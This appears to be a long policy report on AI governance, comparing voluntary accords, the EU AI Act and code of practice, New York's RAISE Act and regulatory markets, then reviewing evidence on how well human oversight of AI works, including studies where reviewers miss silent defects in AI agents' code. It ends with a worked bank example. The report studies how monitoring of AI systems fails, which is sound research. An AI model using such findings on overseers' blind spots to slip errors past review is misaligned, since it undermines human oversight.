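President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

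The terms are also broad, since an "outside auditor" could work at any of the four AI Assurance Levels. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and in October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". An overseer can question a company and embarrass it publicly, which may matter to firms that want government contracts. Delegation would be high only if Clayton also had legal authority to interpret the promises and act on a breach.

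The accord ranks near the bottom on all three dimensions, and it is less precise than Anthropic's own policy. The ladder would place it higher, with industry codes or even co-regulation, because several companies and a government took part.

### The EU's code and the law behind it

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from parts of this. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

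These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into line. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, a date left unchanged by the July amendment that postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or recall it, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the EU. Obligation and delegation are therefore both high, but precision is only moderate because terms such as an "adequate" level of cybersecurity leave a lot to interpretation.

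The code of practice adds much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. For example, the Act only requires reports "without undue delay", but a company that signs the safety and security chapter must normally send the authorities an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

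Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act, whereas a company that signed can point to the code. The code is a good example of co-regulation because it gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet legally binding duties.

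Rating the code without the Act is misleading. The code alone resembles a non-binding agreement with an active secretariat, but together with the Act it is closer to a detailed regulation that lets companies propose alternatives. Enforcement began only months ago, so it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will judge those alternatives.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it the following spring. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). WXXI News reported in October that developers had to register from November. So at the end of November, the act's main duties had been enacted but were not yet binding.

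The Act will require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report any safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Officials can easily check whether a developer met the deadline, but the framework is harder to check because the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, as under Illinois's audit law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

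The ratings also omit the size of the penalties. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine under the EU's rules would be €600 million, while a first violation in New York would cost less than 0.01 per cent of its revenue. Both laws rate high on obligation and delegation, but a company could treat New York's fine as a minor expense. The risk of a public lawsuit may deter it more.

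The ratings also don't measure how long a rule will last. Congress could override New York's law, and Mowshowitz describes a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. He thought the bill had good provisions but was not clearly better than no bill.

### A grid for comparing AI laws

Alanoca and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, warn that people use "AI regulation" for voluntary guidance as well as enforceable law, which can make the public feel safer than it is. They give the example of the UK's 2023 policy paper on AI regulation, which created no binding requirements. They therefore excluded soft law and built a grid, in effect a Matrix, to compare what governments require. It has eleven metrics:

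- the law itself: whether it has been adopted, whether it is new or adapts older law, and how mature the country's other digital laws are;
- its scope: whom it covers, and whether it targets technologies, applications or both;
- its method: whether it acts before harm (*ex ante*), after harm (*ex post*) or both, and how it puts its rules into practice, for example through standards and audits;
- its force: how officials enforce it, and what sanctions they can impose;
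- its politics: who took part in drafting it, and how far it fits international agreements.

The researchers interviewed regulators and other experts, then applied the grid to five instruments. Part of the result looks like this:

| Instrument | Status in early 2025 | Main target | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted | Applications and general-purpose models | Largely centralised |
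| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Powerful models | Spread across agencies |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | Stalled bill | Applications and general-purpose models | Largely centralised |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | In force | Generative AI | Highly centralised |
| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate only | Applications and general-purpose models | Spread across agencies |

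All five combined rules that apply before harm occurs with rules that apply afterwards, though the EU relied more on checks before a system reaches the market and the United States traditionally relied more on lawsuits and penalties after harm. Soft law generally came before binding law. For example, the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines preceded the AI Act. GovAI finds the same pattern in companies' safety frameworks, which it describes as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act.

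Alanoca and colleagues also found that business often dominated consultation. In Canada, 216 of the 253 stakeholders consulted came from the business sector. This doesn't prove that companies got what they wanted, but it is a reason to check who proposed a law's exemptions and thresholds.

The grid describes what a law does in more detail than Abbott's three dimensions, but it doesn't measure precision. It would record that the AI Act and another law both require audits, but not that only one of them specifies the audit. The selection also doesn't fit well with the focus on binding law, because Canada's and Brazil's texts were only bills. By early 2025, only the EU's and China's instruments were still law. The American order, which had required developers to report on very large training runs, lasted less than 15 months before a new president revoked it. A binding rule can therefore end as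 quickly as a company's pledge if one person has the power to withdraw it.

### Seven models of international institution

National laws apply only within a country's borders, although a large market like the EU can influence how companies behave elsewhere. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international bodies and sorts them into seven models. The examples below come from other fields.

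| Model | What the institution does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts know | The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps states to agree on a response | UN climate conferences |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules | The International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Checks that states or companies comply | Nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency |
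| Stabilisation and emergency response | Prepares for crises and helps to manage them | The World Health Organization in an epidemic |
| International joint research | Pools money and scientists | CERN, the physics laboratory |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Shares a technology more widely | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries |

The models describe an institution's job, not how binding its rules are. A scientific panel can work with almost no obligations on anyone, while an inspectorate needs states to accept binding limits and let outsiders check compliance. It may also take two models to describe one institution. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, both inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

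Even a scientific panel, the least demanding model, has problems. Maas and Villalobos cite the objection that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, whereas researchers still disagree about many AI risks. Companies also hold much of the data that an AI panel would need. The UN General Assembly nevertheless created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Maas and Villalobos also note that the United States has been moving towards non-binding agreements instead of treaties, which makes an inspectorate less likely.

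### The case for voluntary and market-based oversight

Voluntary rules are quick to write and to correct. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, one of them to fix wording that readers had found unclear. But the EU needed years to agree on its rules for high-risk systems and then had to postpone them. A precise statute may also require the wrong safeguards when nobody knows which ones work.

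Soft commitments can also attract parties who would refuse a binding one. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue that states, firms and activists often have good reasons to prefer soft commitments. This helps to explain why six competing companies signed the White House accord. The lack of binding force also limits the accord's value, since companies may face few consequences for breaking promises that were easy to make.

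In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose combining private expertise with legal force. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

A government might set a maximum rate of wrongful loan refusals for the bank. One private regulator might use software to monitor every decision, while another might send inspectors to reread a sample of files. The bank would choose the regulator whose method suited it, and the government would check whether each regulator's clients stayed within the limit. A regulator whose clients exceeded it too often would lose its licence. California's voluntary credential for verification organisations resembles this scheme but lacks the crucial requirement that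 companies hire one.

A regulatory market would have high obligation and high delegation, though much of the delegated authority would go to private firms. Its rules would specify results precisely and leave methods flexible, which is attractive. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, much as factories in Gujarat got favourable reports from auditors they had chosen and paid. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by overseeing the regulators.

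Judging regulators by their results could work for loan refusals, because a bank makes thousands of them and a government can reopen a sample, but it would work much less well for catastrophic risks. If a lenient regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year and a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1 per cent chance, probably neither group will have caused one after five years. The government would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires the expertise it had hoped the regulators would provide.

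### The case for statute

The history of Anthropic's pledge is the best argument for legislation, and Anthropic makes a large part of that argument itself. If pausing would put a company too far behind competitors that continue, its promise to pause is least reliable when people most need it. A law that binds every developer removes that disadvantage, at least within its jurisdiction. Anthropic concludes that third parties should probably decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

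Amodei went further in his November essay, which Mathur reports called for a law with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and measures to control the pace of development. Regulators would be able to block a company from releasing a model, or even training it or using it internally, if they considered the risk unacceptable. Such a law would be much stronger than the RAISE Act, which mainly requires developers to publish and follow their own plans.

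A company that already does expensive safety work may also support such a law because it would impose similar costs on competitors. The proposal may still be sound, but that motive is a reason to read the details, particularly any clause that replaces stricter state laws. Statutes also cover companies that refuse voluntary commitments. For example, the AI Act applies to the models Meta offers in the EU, even though Meta could decline the EU's voluntary code.

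The main risk of statute is that legislators will fix the wrong details or let the industry choose them. The EU's approach to general-purpose models reduces the risk of fixing the wrong details by putting the duty and the penalties in law and most of the technical detail in a code that is easier to revise. It does less to limit the industry's influence, because companies helped write the code. This is still better than a pledge that a company can withdraw or a statute that fixes every test in advance, provided the Commission is willing to reject weak alternative ways of complying from companies that didn't sign the code.

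## Whether the type of oversight predicts how well it works

The type of oversight limits what harm it can prevent, but it is a poor guide to how much harm it prevents within those limits, which regulators also want to know. Oversight can't prevent a wrong loan refusal if nobody can intervene before it goes out, and a yearly audit can't undo irreversible harm. But even when a law forces a bank to put a clerk in the loop for every refusal, applicants benefit only if the clerk stops the ones that are wrong.

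### Three kinds of rule

Green sorted the 41 policies in his survey into three types, from least to most strict:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. All of them are laws or bills, and twelve give people a right to human review after an automated decision.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Ten of these are manuals, rulings and other documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare, which stress that officials can override the score.
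- Seven require "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information.

Green found little evidence that the higher types in this ranking offer better protection. An organisation can technically meet the requirements of the first type with a nominal reviewer. Under the second, officials can actually override the system, but they often misjudge when to do so. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants.

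The third type works little better. In the studies Green reviewed, explanations of an algorithm did not help people use its predictions, and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Green thinks the problem is partly built in, because organisations adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask those staff to check its predictions.

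Green himself mentions some contrary evidence, an evaluation in which child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. And a judge who detains someone against a tool's advice isn't necessarily wrong, since nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. But neither point shows that the requirements work.

### Experiments with risk scores

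*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested 554 people recruited online. Each participant read 25 short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score from a statistical model. Courts had released all the defendants, so the researchers knew what had happened.

| | People without the score | People with the score | Score alone |
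|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |
| Average accuracy reward (maximum 1) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |

A false positive is a defendant whom the participant or model rated as likely to break the terms of release (with a 50 per cent cut-off) but who didn't break them. The score helped participants, but they would have done better by copying it. The ten participants who said they copied it earned the highest average reward of any group, though ten people are too few to prove much. By this measure, an overseer who approves every output would do better than one who considers each case.

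Participants also misjudged their own performance, since those who were more confident tended to do worse. When the score was higher than the average estimate of people who hadn't seen it, it influenced participants' estimates 26 per cent more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones.

In a second set of experiments, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen added loan applications and tried six ways of presenting the score or organising the task. Nearly every version improved accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell how well they or the model had performed in any version, and racial bias persisted in all of them. In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2020) warn of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which an algorithm is supposed to improve people's decisions and the same people are supposed to correct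 the algorithm. They also note that their participants were members of the public, so judges and loan officers might behave differently.

### The same class with opposite results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws on more evidence, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

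People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison gave −0.27 for decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing a text. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Deciding whether to approve a loan refusal is a decision task, so the relevant figure is −0.27.

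In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Nearly all of them would therefore be in the same oversight class, yet their results varied enormously. One team used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI system for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
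| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Compared with the AI alone, adding a person lowered accuracy by four percentage points in the first task and raised it by 17 in the second. The same pattern held across the experiments. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. If so, clerks who used to correct a bank's scoring system could start adding mistakes after the bank upgraded it, even if the approval rule stayed the same.

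The negative average is too narrow to judge human oversight as a whole. If the law forbids a bank to let the AI decide alone, the comparison with unaided people matters more, and people working with AI did well on that comparison. The baseline is also slightly too high, because the better performer was chosen after the results were known, and luck can raise either score. Average accuracy may hide rare breakdowns, and a meta-analysis by Onnasch and her colleagues suggests that people handle these worse when automation does more of the work.

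Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. Similarly, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

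Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the job. Dividing the work this way is promising, but the comparison doesn't prove that it caused the improvement. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They excluded work that hadn't yet passed peer review, which probably leaves out many tests of the newest models.

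### Reviewers of AI agents

Experiments on people who check AI agents are fewer and smaller. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing an agent that wrote code containing silent defects, which produce no error message. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Some produced useful evidence but misread it. Their detection rate varied greatly between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same.

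A log of this work would have shown people running tests, which would have looked reassuring. The paper therefore separates *perceived* oversight (how well people think they are doing), *behavioural* oversight (what they do) and *effective* oversight (whether it exposes the problem). An auditor who counts a clerk's clicks measures only behavioural oversight.

Better displays may not make overseers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. When shown a long list of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large consequences. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Such overseers could be more dangerous than before if managers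 respond by assigning them more cases.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they run. If that is right, the timing of oversight, which is one of the features used to classify it, would help predict how well it works. A convincing test would give the same agent and the same errors to two groups, one watching live and one reviewing afterwards. Researchers also need to study oversight in ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most research on AI oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled, mostly artificial tasks.

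### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight, which depend on the overseer's situation rather than on what the type of oversight is called. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes them as saying that a person is effective "if and only if" all four hold. The examples in the last column are invented.

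| Condition | Meaning | How a bank clerk could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can influence the system and its effects | Only a manager can reverse a refusal |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows what matters about the situation | The screen shows the score but not the debt behind it |
| Self-control | The overseer can act autonomously and stay attentive | The clerk is on the 300th file of the day |
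| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to do the job well | The clerk earns a bonus for clearing files quickly |

"In the loop" and "on the loop" mostly describe the first condition. This helps explain why the type of oversight is a poor predictor of how well it works, since two clerks with the same power can differ on all the other conditions. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* could inspect and test the code, but many lacked the knowledge that would have led them to the defect.

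The conditions are better for diagnosing a failure than for predicting a result, because each is a matter of degree and the account has no thresholds. "If and only if" is also too strong if "effective" means catching most errors, because an attentive, well-informed and well-meaning clerk can still make a mistake.

### The framework from Dagstuhl

In the summer of 2025, specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to try to define human oversight. The resulting framework, by Gaube and colleagues, defines it as deliberate monitoring and intervention that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is easier to measure than the AI Act's undefined "effective".

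The framework separates the *task layer*, where the AI system and its users do the work, from the *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work, assess the risks, decide what to do and intervene. Monitoring can fail because the right information isn't available, or because the overseer misses or misinterprets it. Intervention can fail because the overseer lacks authority or skill, or because no suitable action exists in the time available.

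Oversight can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways:

- *Handover*: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.
- *Error detection*: a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
- *Synergy*: a person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, up to the point where the combination outperforms both the person and the system.

The negative averages in the two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues show that most human-AI combinations fail to reach synergy. A reviewer in such a combination may still catch many bad outputs but do net damage by changing good ones.

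Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Applying the template was enough to find that flaw, but only a test with real overseers could establish how many errors they would miss.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

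A bank can also test clerks during their real work, besides giving them a prepared set of files with known errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting made-up failures, known bad outputs or replays of past near misses among the cases awaiting approval, and measuring whether the overseers catch them. The bank would have to remove the planted refusals before any letter went out.

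The bank also has to count false alarms, meaning correct refusals that clerks reverse. Suppose the scoring system proposes 10,000 refusals a month and 4 per cent of them are wrong. The clerks catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones and reverse 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| | 400 wrong refusals | 9,600 correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk reverses the refusal | 240 caught | 480 false alarms |
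| Clerk lets it stand | 160 missed | 9,120 rightly left alone |

Without the clerks, the bank would make 400 wrong decisions. With them it makes 640, the 160 they missed and the 480 they added. They may still be worthwhile, because a wrongful refusal and a bad loan do different amounts of harm. The clerks reduce total harm if

*p* × *h* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

where *p* is the share of refusals that are wrong, *h* the share of those that clerks catch, *f* their false alarm rate, *W* the harm of a wrongful refusal and *B* the harm of a loan that the bank should have refused. Here, a wrongful refusal would have to be more than twice as harmful as a bad loan.

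Now suppose the system is worse and 20 per cent of its refusals are wrong. With the same skill, the clerks would catch 1,200 of the 2,000 errors and add 400 of their own, cutting the total to 1,200. A regulator who knew only that the bank had a human in the loop could not tell these two situations apart.

The example also shows why the number of reversals is a bad measure of oversight quality. The clerks in the first case reverse 720 refusals a month, but two thirds of those reversals are mistakes. Green is right that frequent disagreement with an algorithm may only mean people are overriding it badly, although some official guidance treats it as a sign of meaningful review.

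Small tests with planted errors give imprecise results. If a clerk catches 12 of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 69 per cent. Clerks may also be unusually alert if they know a test is under way, and the bank can only plant the kinds of errors it has already thought of. If the planted errors are all obvious, the clerks will pass and still miss silent defects like those in the coding study.

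It can also be hard to tell which real refusals were wrong, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The bank could ask independent experts to re-examine a random sample, although they can make mistakes too. Despite these problems, a regulator would learn far more from a planted-error test with a published false alarm rate than from the class of oversight.

### What a reviewer is for besides catching errors

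A required reviewer may be valuable even if they catch few errors. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed accountability, human autonomy and reducing risk among the possible aims of oversight. She also included examining an output after someone has contested it. For example, a refused applicant needs somebody who can listen to an objection, give reasons and change the decision.

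A good argument for appeals is that they can give reviewers relevant information the machine lacked, such as a letter proving that an applicant's debt is closed. In many of the experiments, people had little or no such information, so a low catch rate there doesn't show that appeals are useless. Green objects that a right to later review puts the burden on people after the decision has harmed them, and that many lack the knowledge or means to use it. A bank could ease this problem by telling every refused applicant which facts counted against them and how to dispute those facts.

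The argument from accountability is weaker because, as Green points out, vendors and agencies can shift blame to front-line staff. In his example, police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

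Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. It follows that a clerk who has fitting intentions but lacks the time or information to oversee effectively is not morally responsible for the errors they miss. An investigator who relies on the clerk's signature may therefore blame the wrong person. A regulator that wants accountability would do better to hold the executive who approved the arrangement responsible, and to ask that executive for the results of the planted-error test.

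## One system classified under every scheme

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to process 10,000 money-laundering alerts a month. Each alert is a warning that a payment or pattern of payments looks suspicious. The system scores the alerts for risk and closes 9,600 of them itself. It sends the other 400 to analysts with a recommendation, and the analysts decide whether to close each one or investigate. A week later, staff check 96 (1 per cent) of the alerts the system closed. Staff can reopen an alert, and managers can change the system's settings or switch it off.

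An internal risk team, an outside auditor and a financial regulator check the bank. The law requires the bank to look for money laundering but doesn't set the share of alerts that people must review, so the bank sets that share in its own policy.

People review 400 of the 10,000 alerts, or 4 per cent, before closure. The later checks bring the total to 496, or 4.96 per cent.

### Four arrangements with one name

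The invented bank is based on an example from Prove AI, a vendor of tools for making AI auditable. Prove AI describes four ways to run an alert queue, all of which it says ship under the label "human in the loop":

- *Approval before action*: an analyst decides every alert.
- *Exception-only escalation*: the system handles alerts below a risk threshold and sends the rest to an analyst.
- *Spot-check sampling*: the system decides every alert, and staff later review a sample.
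- *Post-hoc confirmation*: the system decides every alert, and somebody signs off the batch, or a summary of it, at the end of the period.

The invented bank combines escalation with sampling. Prove AI gives no figures on how common each arrangement is, and it has a commercial reason to judge existing controls inadequate. But its main point doesn't depend on such figures, because a buyer who reads only "human in the loop" can't tell which of the four arrangements they would get.

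Prove AI proposes to separate them with a *coverage ratio*, roughly the share of items in a period that a person reviewed, though it acknowledges that this isn't a standard measure. Approval before action has a ratio of 1.0, while the invented bank's ratio is 0.0496. A bank that reviewed 496 alerts *before* closing them would have the same ratio but a better chance of stopping a payment, so it is better to report the shares reviewed before and after closure separately.

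The ratio also depends on what the bank counts. If the 10,000 alerts came from 5 million transactions, the number of alerts people reviewed was only about 0.01 per cent of the number of transactions.

### The bank's labels

The first table classifies the running system. "Split" means that the scheme gives no single answer for the whole queue.

| Scheme | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loop terms, usual sense | Split: in for the 400, out for the 9,600 | Analysts must decide the 400, but nobody watches the rest close |
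| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | Split: 3 for the 400, 8 for the 9,600 | The system recommends on the 400, and keeps a record of the rest for anyone who asks |
| Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions | High for acquiring and analysing information; split for choosing and carrying out | People choose and act only on the 400 |
| SAE's driving levels and the Pentagon's weapon classes | None | They cover only road vehicles and weapons |
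| EU expert group's three models | Split: in for the 400, on for the 9,600, in command for the whole | Managers also decide whether to use the system at all |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably none | The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't name money-laundering checks by banks |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably none | Closing an alert leaves the customer's account alone, and analysts decide the rest |
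| Draft European standard | Alert-triggered intervention and retrospective review | It classifies each measure, so both can apply |
| Manheim and Homewood's matrix | In the loop for the 400, after the loop for the 96 | It also records each measure separately |
| OECD levels | Split: no autonomy for the 400, high for the 9,600 | Analysts can ignore a recommendation but can't veto a closure |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Level 4 | The system does part of its job without outside intervention |
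| CSET's incident levels | Split: 3 for the 400, 1 for the 9,600 | The level depends on which alert went wrong |
| Baum and Laux | Split: analysts in the loop for the 400, checkers asynchronously on the loop for the 9,600 | The 400 can't close without an analyst, and the rest can |
| Chiodo and colleagues | Split: endpoint action for the 400, at most trivial monitoring for the 9,600 | Only the analysts' answers determine an output |
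| Singh's relationships | Split: delegation for the 400, oversight for the 9,600 | The system hands over some alerts, and staff choose when to step in on others |
| Feng and colleagues' user roles | Level 4, approver | The system contacts people only about hard cases |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile | Unclear for efficacy | A closed alert is a real effect, but it isn't physical and needs no human intermediary |
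| Mirsky's levels | Unclear: 3 or 4 | The system hands over hard cases, like the surgical robot, but supervisors can override it, like the warehouse robot |
| Mitchell and colleagues' levels | Router, second from the bottom | The model chooses between two paths that a developer wrote |
| Zheng and colleagues' two ratings | Permission A4; capability unclear | Nobody approves each closure, but a simple classifier rated C1 could have only A1 |
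| Gartner's levels | Split: advise on the 400, act autonomously on the 9,600 | Permission differs by action |

The second table classifies the checks on the bank. It leaves out maturity models, which need many more facts, and schemes that compare whole countries or treaties.

| Scheme | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines model | Risk team: second line | It monitors the people who run the queue |
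| First, second and third parties | Auditor: third party | It belongs to neither the bank nor a customer |
| Object of the audit | Unclear | The auditor could examine the bank, the model or the queue |
| AI Assurance Levels | None | They cover companies that develop general-purpose AI close to the best available |
| Ladder of binding rules | Split: statute for monitoring, company policy for the reviews | The law leaves the share of reviews to the bank |
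| Obligation, precision and delegation | Split: high, low, high for the statute; low, high, low for the policy | A regulator enforces a vague duty, and the bank can rewrite its exact one |

Nearly all the splits in the first table fall between the 400 alerts and the 9,600. Even a scheme that gives the whole queue one label can mislead, because the bank could accurately cite another scheme that rates the same software very differently. The closures have the highest autonomy on the OECD's scale because no person takes part, but the software would rank near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because it can only close an alert or pass it on.

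The analysts are especially hard to classify under the causal definitions in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. If the whole queue is one process, they aren't in the loop, because 9,600 alerts close without them. They aren't on the loop either, because they don't stand outside the process, and 400 alerts wait for them. The class depends on which decision is in question, as it does for Baum and Laux's self-driving car. Nobody can intervene in time when the car brakes in an emergency, but a person can set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as anticipatory oversight. The bank manager who sets the risk threshold has the same role, and probably affects more alerts than all the analysts combined.

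### Raising the threshold

If the manager raises the threshold so that only 100 alerts reach the analysts, the system closes the other 9,900, and staff still check 1 per cent of those, or 99. The share of alerts that people review before closure falls from 4 to 1 per cent, and the share they review either before or after closure falls from 4.96 to 1.99 per cent.

Every class in both tables stays the same. The analysts are still in the loop for the alerts they receive, the user is still an approver, the closures still have high autonomy, and the auditor is still a third party. Only the numbers of alerts change. Prove AI points out that a change that would need a memo if made as policy can be made in the settings without one. The EDPS advises institutions to re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update a system, but a bank could argue that moving a threshold isn't an update.

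The change may be sensible if analysts had never found anything in the 300 alerts they no longer see, because they can now spend more time on the other 100. But suppose 30 of the 300 involve real money laundering. The system now closes all 30, and a random 1 per cent check has about a one in four chance of including any of them (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 per cent). Random checks are inefficient because the new mistakes are concentrated just below the threshold. If staff drew all 99 checks from those 300 alerts, they would expect to find about ten of the 30, but they would miss any new kind of laundering that scores low.

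### What "human-on-the-loop" means in four schemes

Whether the bank has a human on the loop for the closures depends on whose definition it uses.

| Source | Definition in brief | Do the system's closures qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | People can intervene during design and monitor the system's operation | Yes, if the weekly checks count as monitoring |
| OECD, 2022 | The system acts unless a person vetoes the action | No, because nobody can veto a closure beforehand |
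| Singapore, 2020 | A person supervises, and can take over when something unexpected happens | Unclear, because people can take over but find out a week late |
| Baum and Laux, 2026 | The system runs by default, and a person outside the process can prevent, change or override its outputs | Yes, asynchronously, if the checks can change how the system handles later alerts |

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same approach, in which people can adjust parameters while the system runs. Its example is a navigation system that offers several routes. The driver picks one and can change it later because of traffic. But if the system waits for the driver to pick, Baum and Laux would put the driver *in* the loop for that choice.

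*Principles into Practice*, which deals with military AI, distinguishes a person over the loop from a person on the loop. The person over the loop has strategic oversight but may have less information or less ability to intervene. A bank using these terms might describe its weekly checkers as over the loop, while a bank in Singapore would have no separate term for them.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, would probably classify oversight of the whole queue as on-the-loop. They use the term for an AI system that processes most reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and flags those it can't handle, and they name financial fraud detection as another suitable use. But they reserve on-the-loop oversight for low-risk systems, so their label is partly a recommendation. Someone who considers money laundering a serious risk could accept their description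 of the queue and still reject the label.

### Why the labels disagree

The same system most often gets different labels because schemes label different units. Singapore's framework gives the example of Suade Labs, which sells software that helps financial firms comply with regulations. Suade puts a human in the loop for decisions, because interpreting the results takes expertise and mistakes are expensive. It puts a human over the loop for tuning the model, because some customers would rather miss a problem than get a false alarm. Both labels are reasonable, but either one alone would describe only part of the arrangement.

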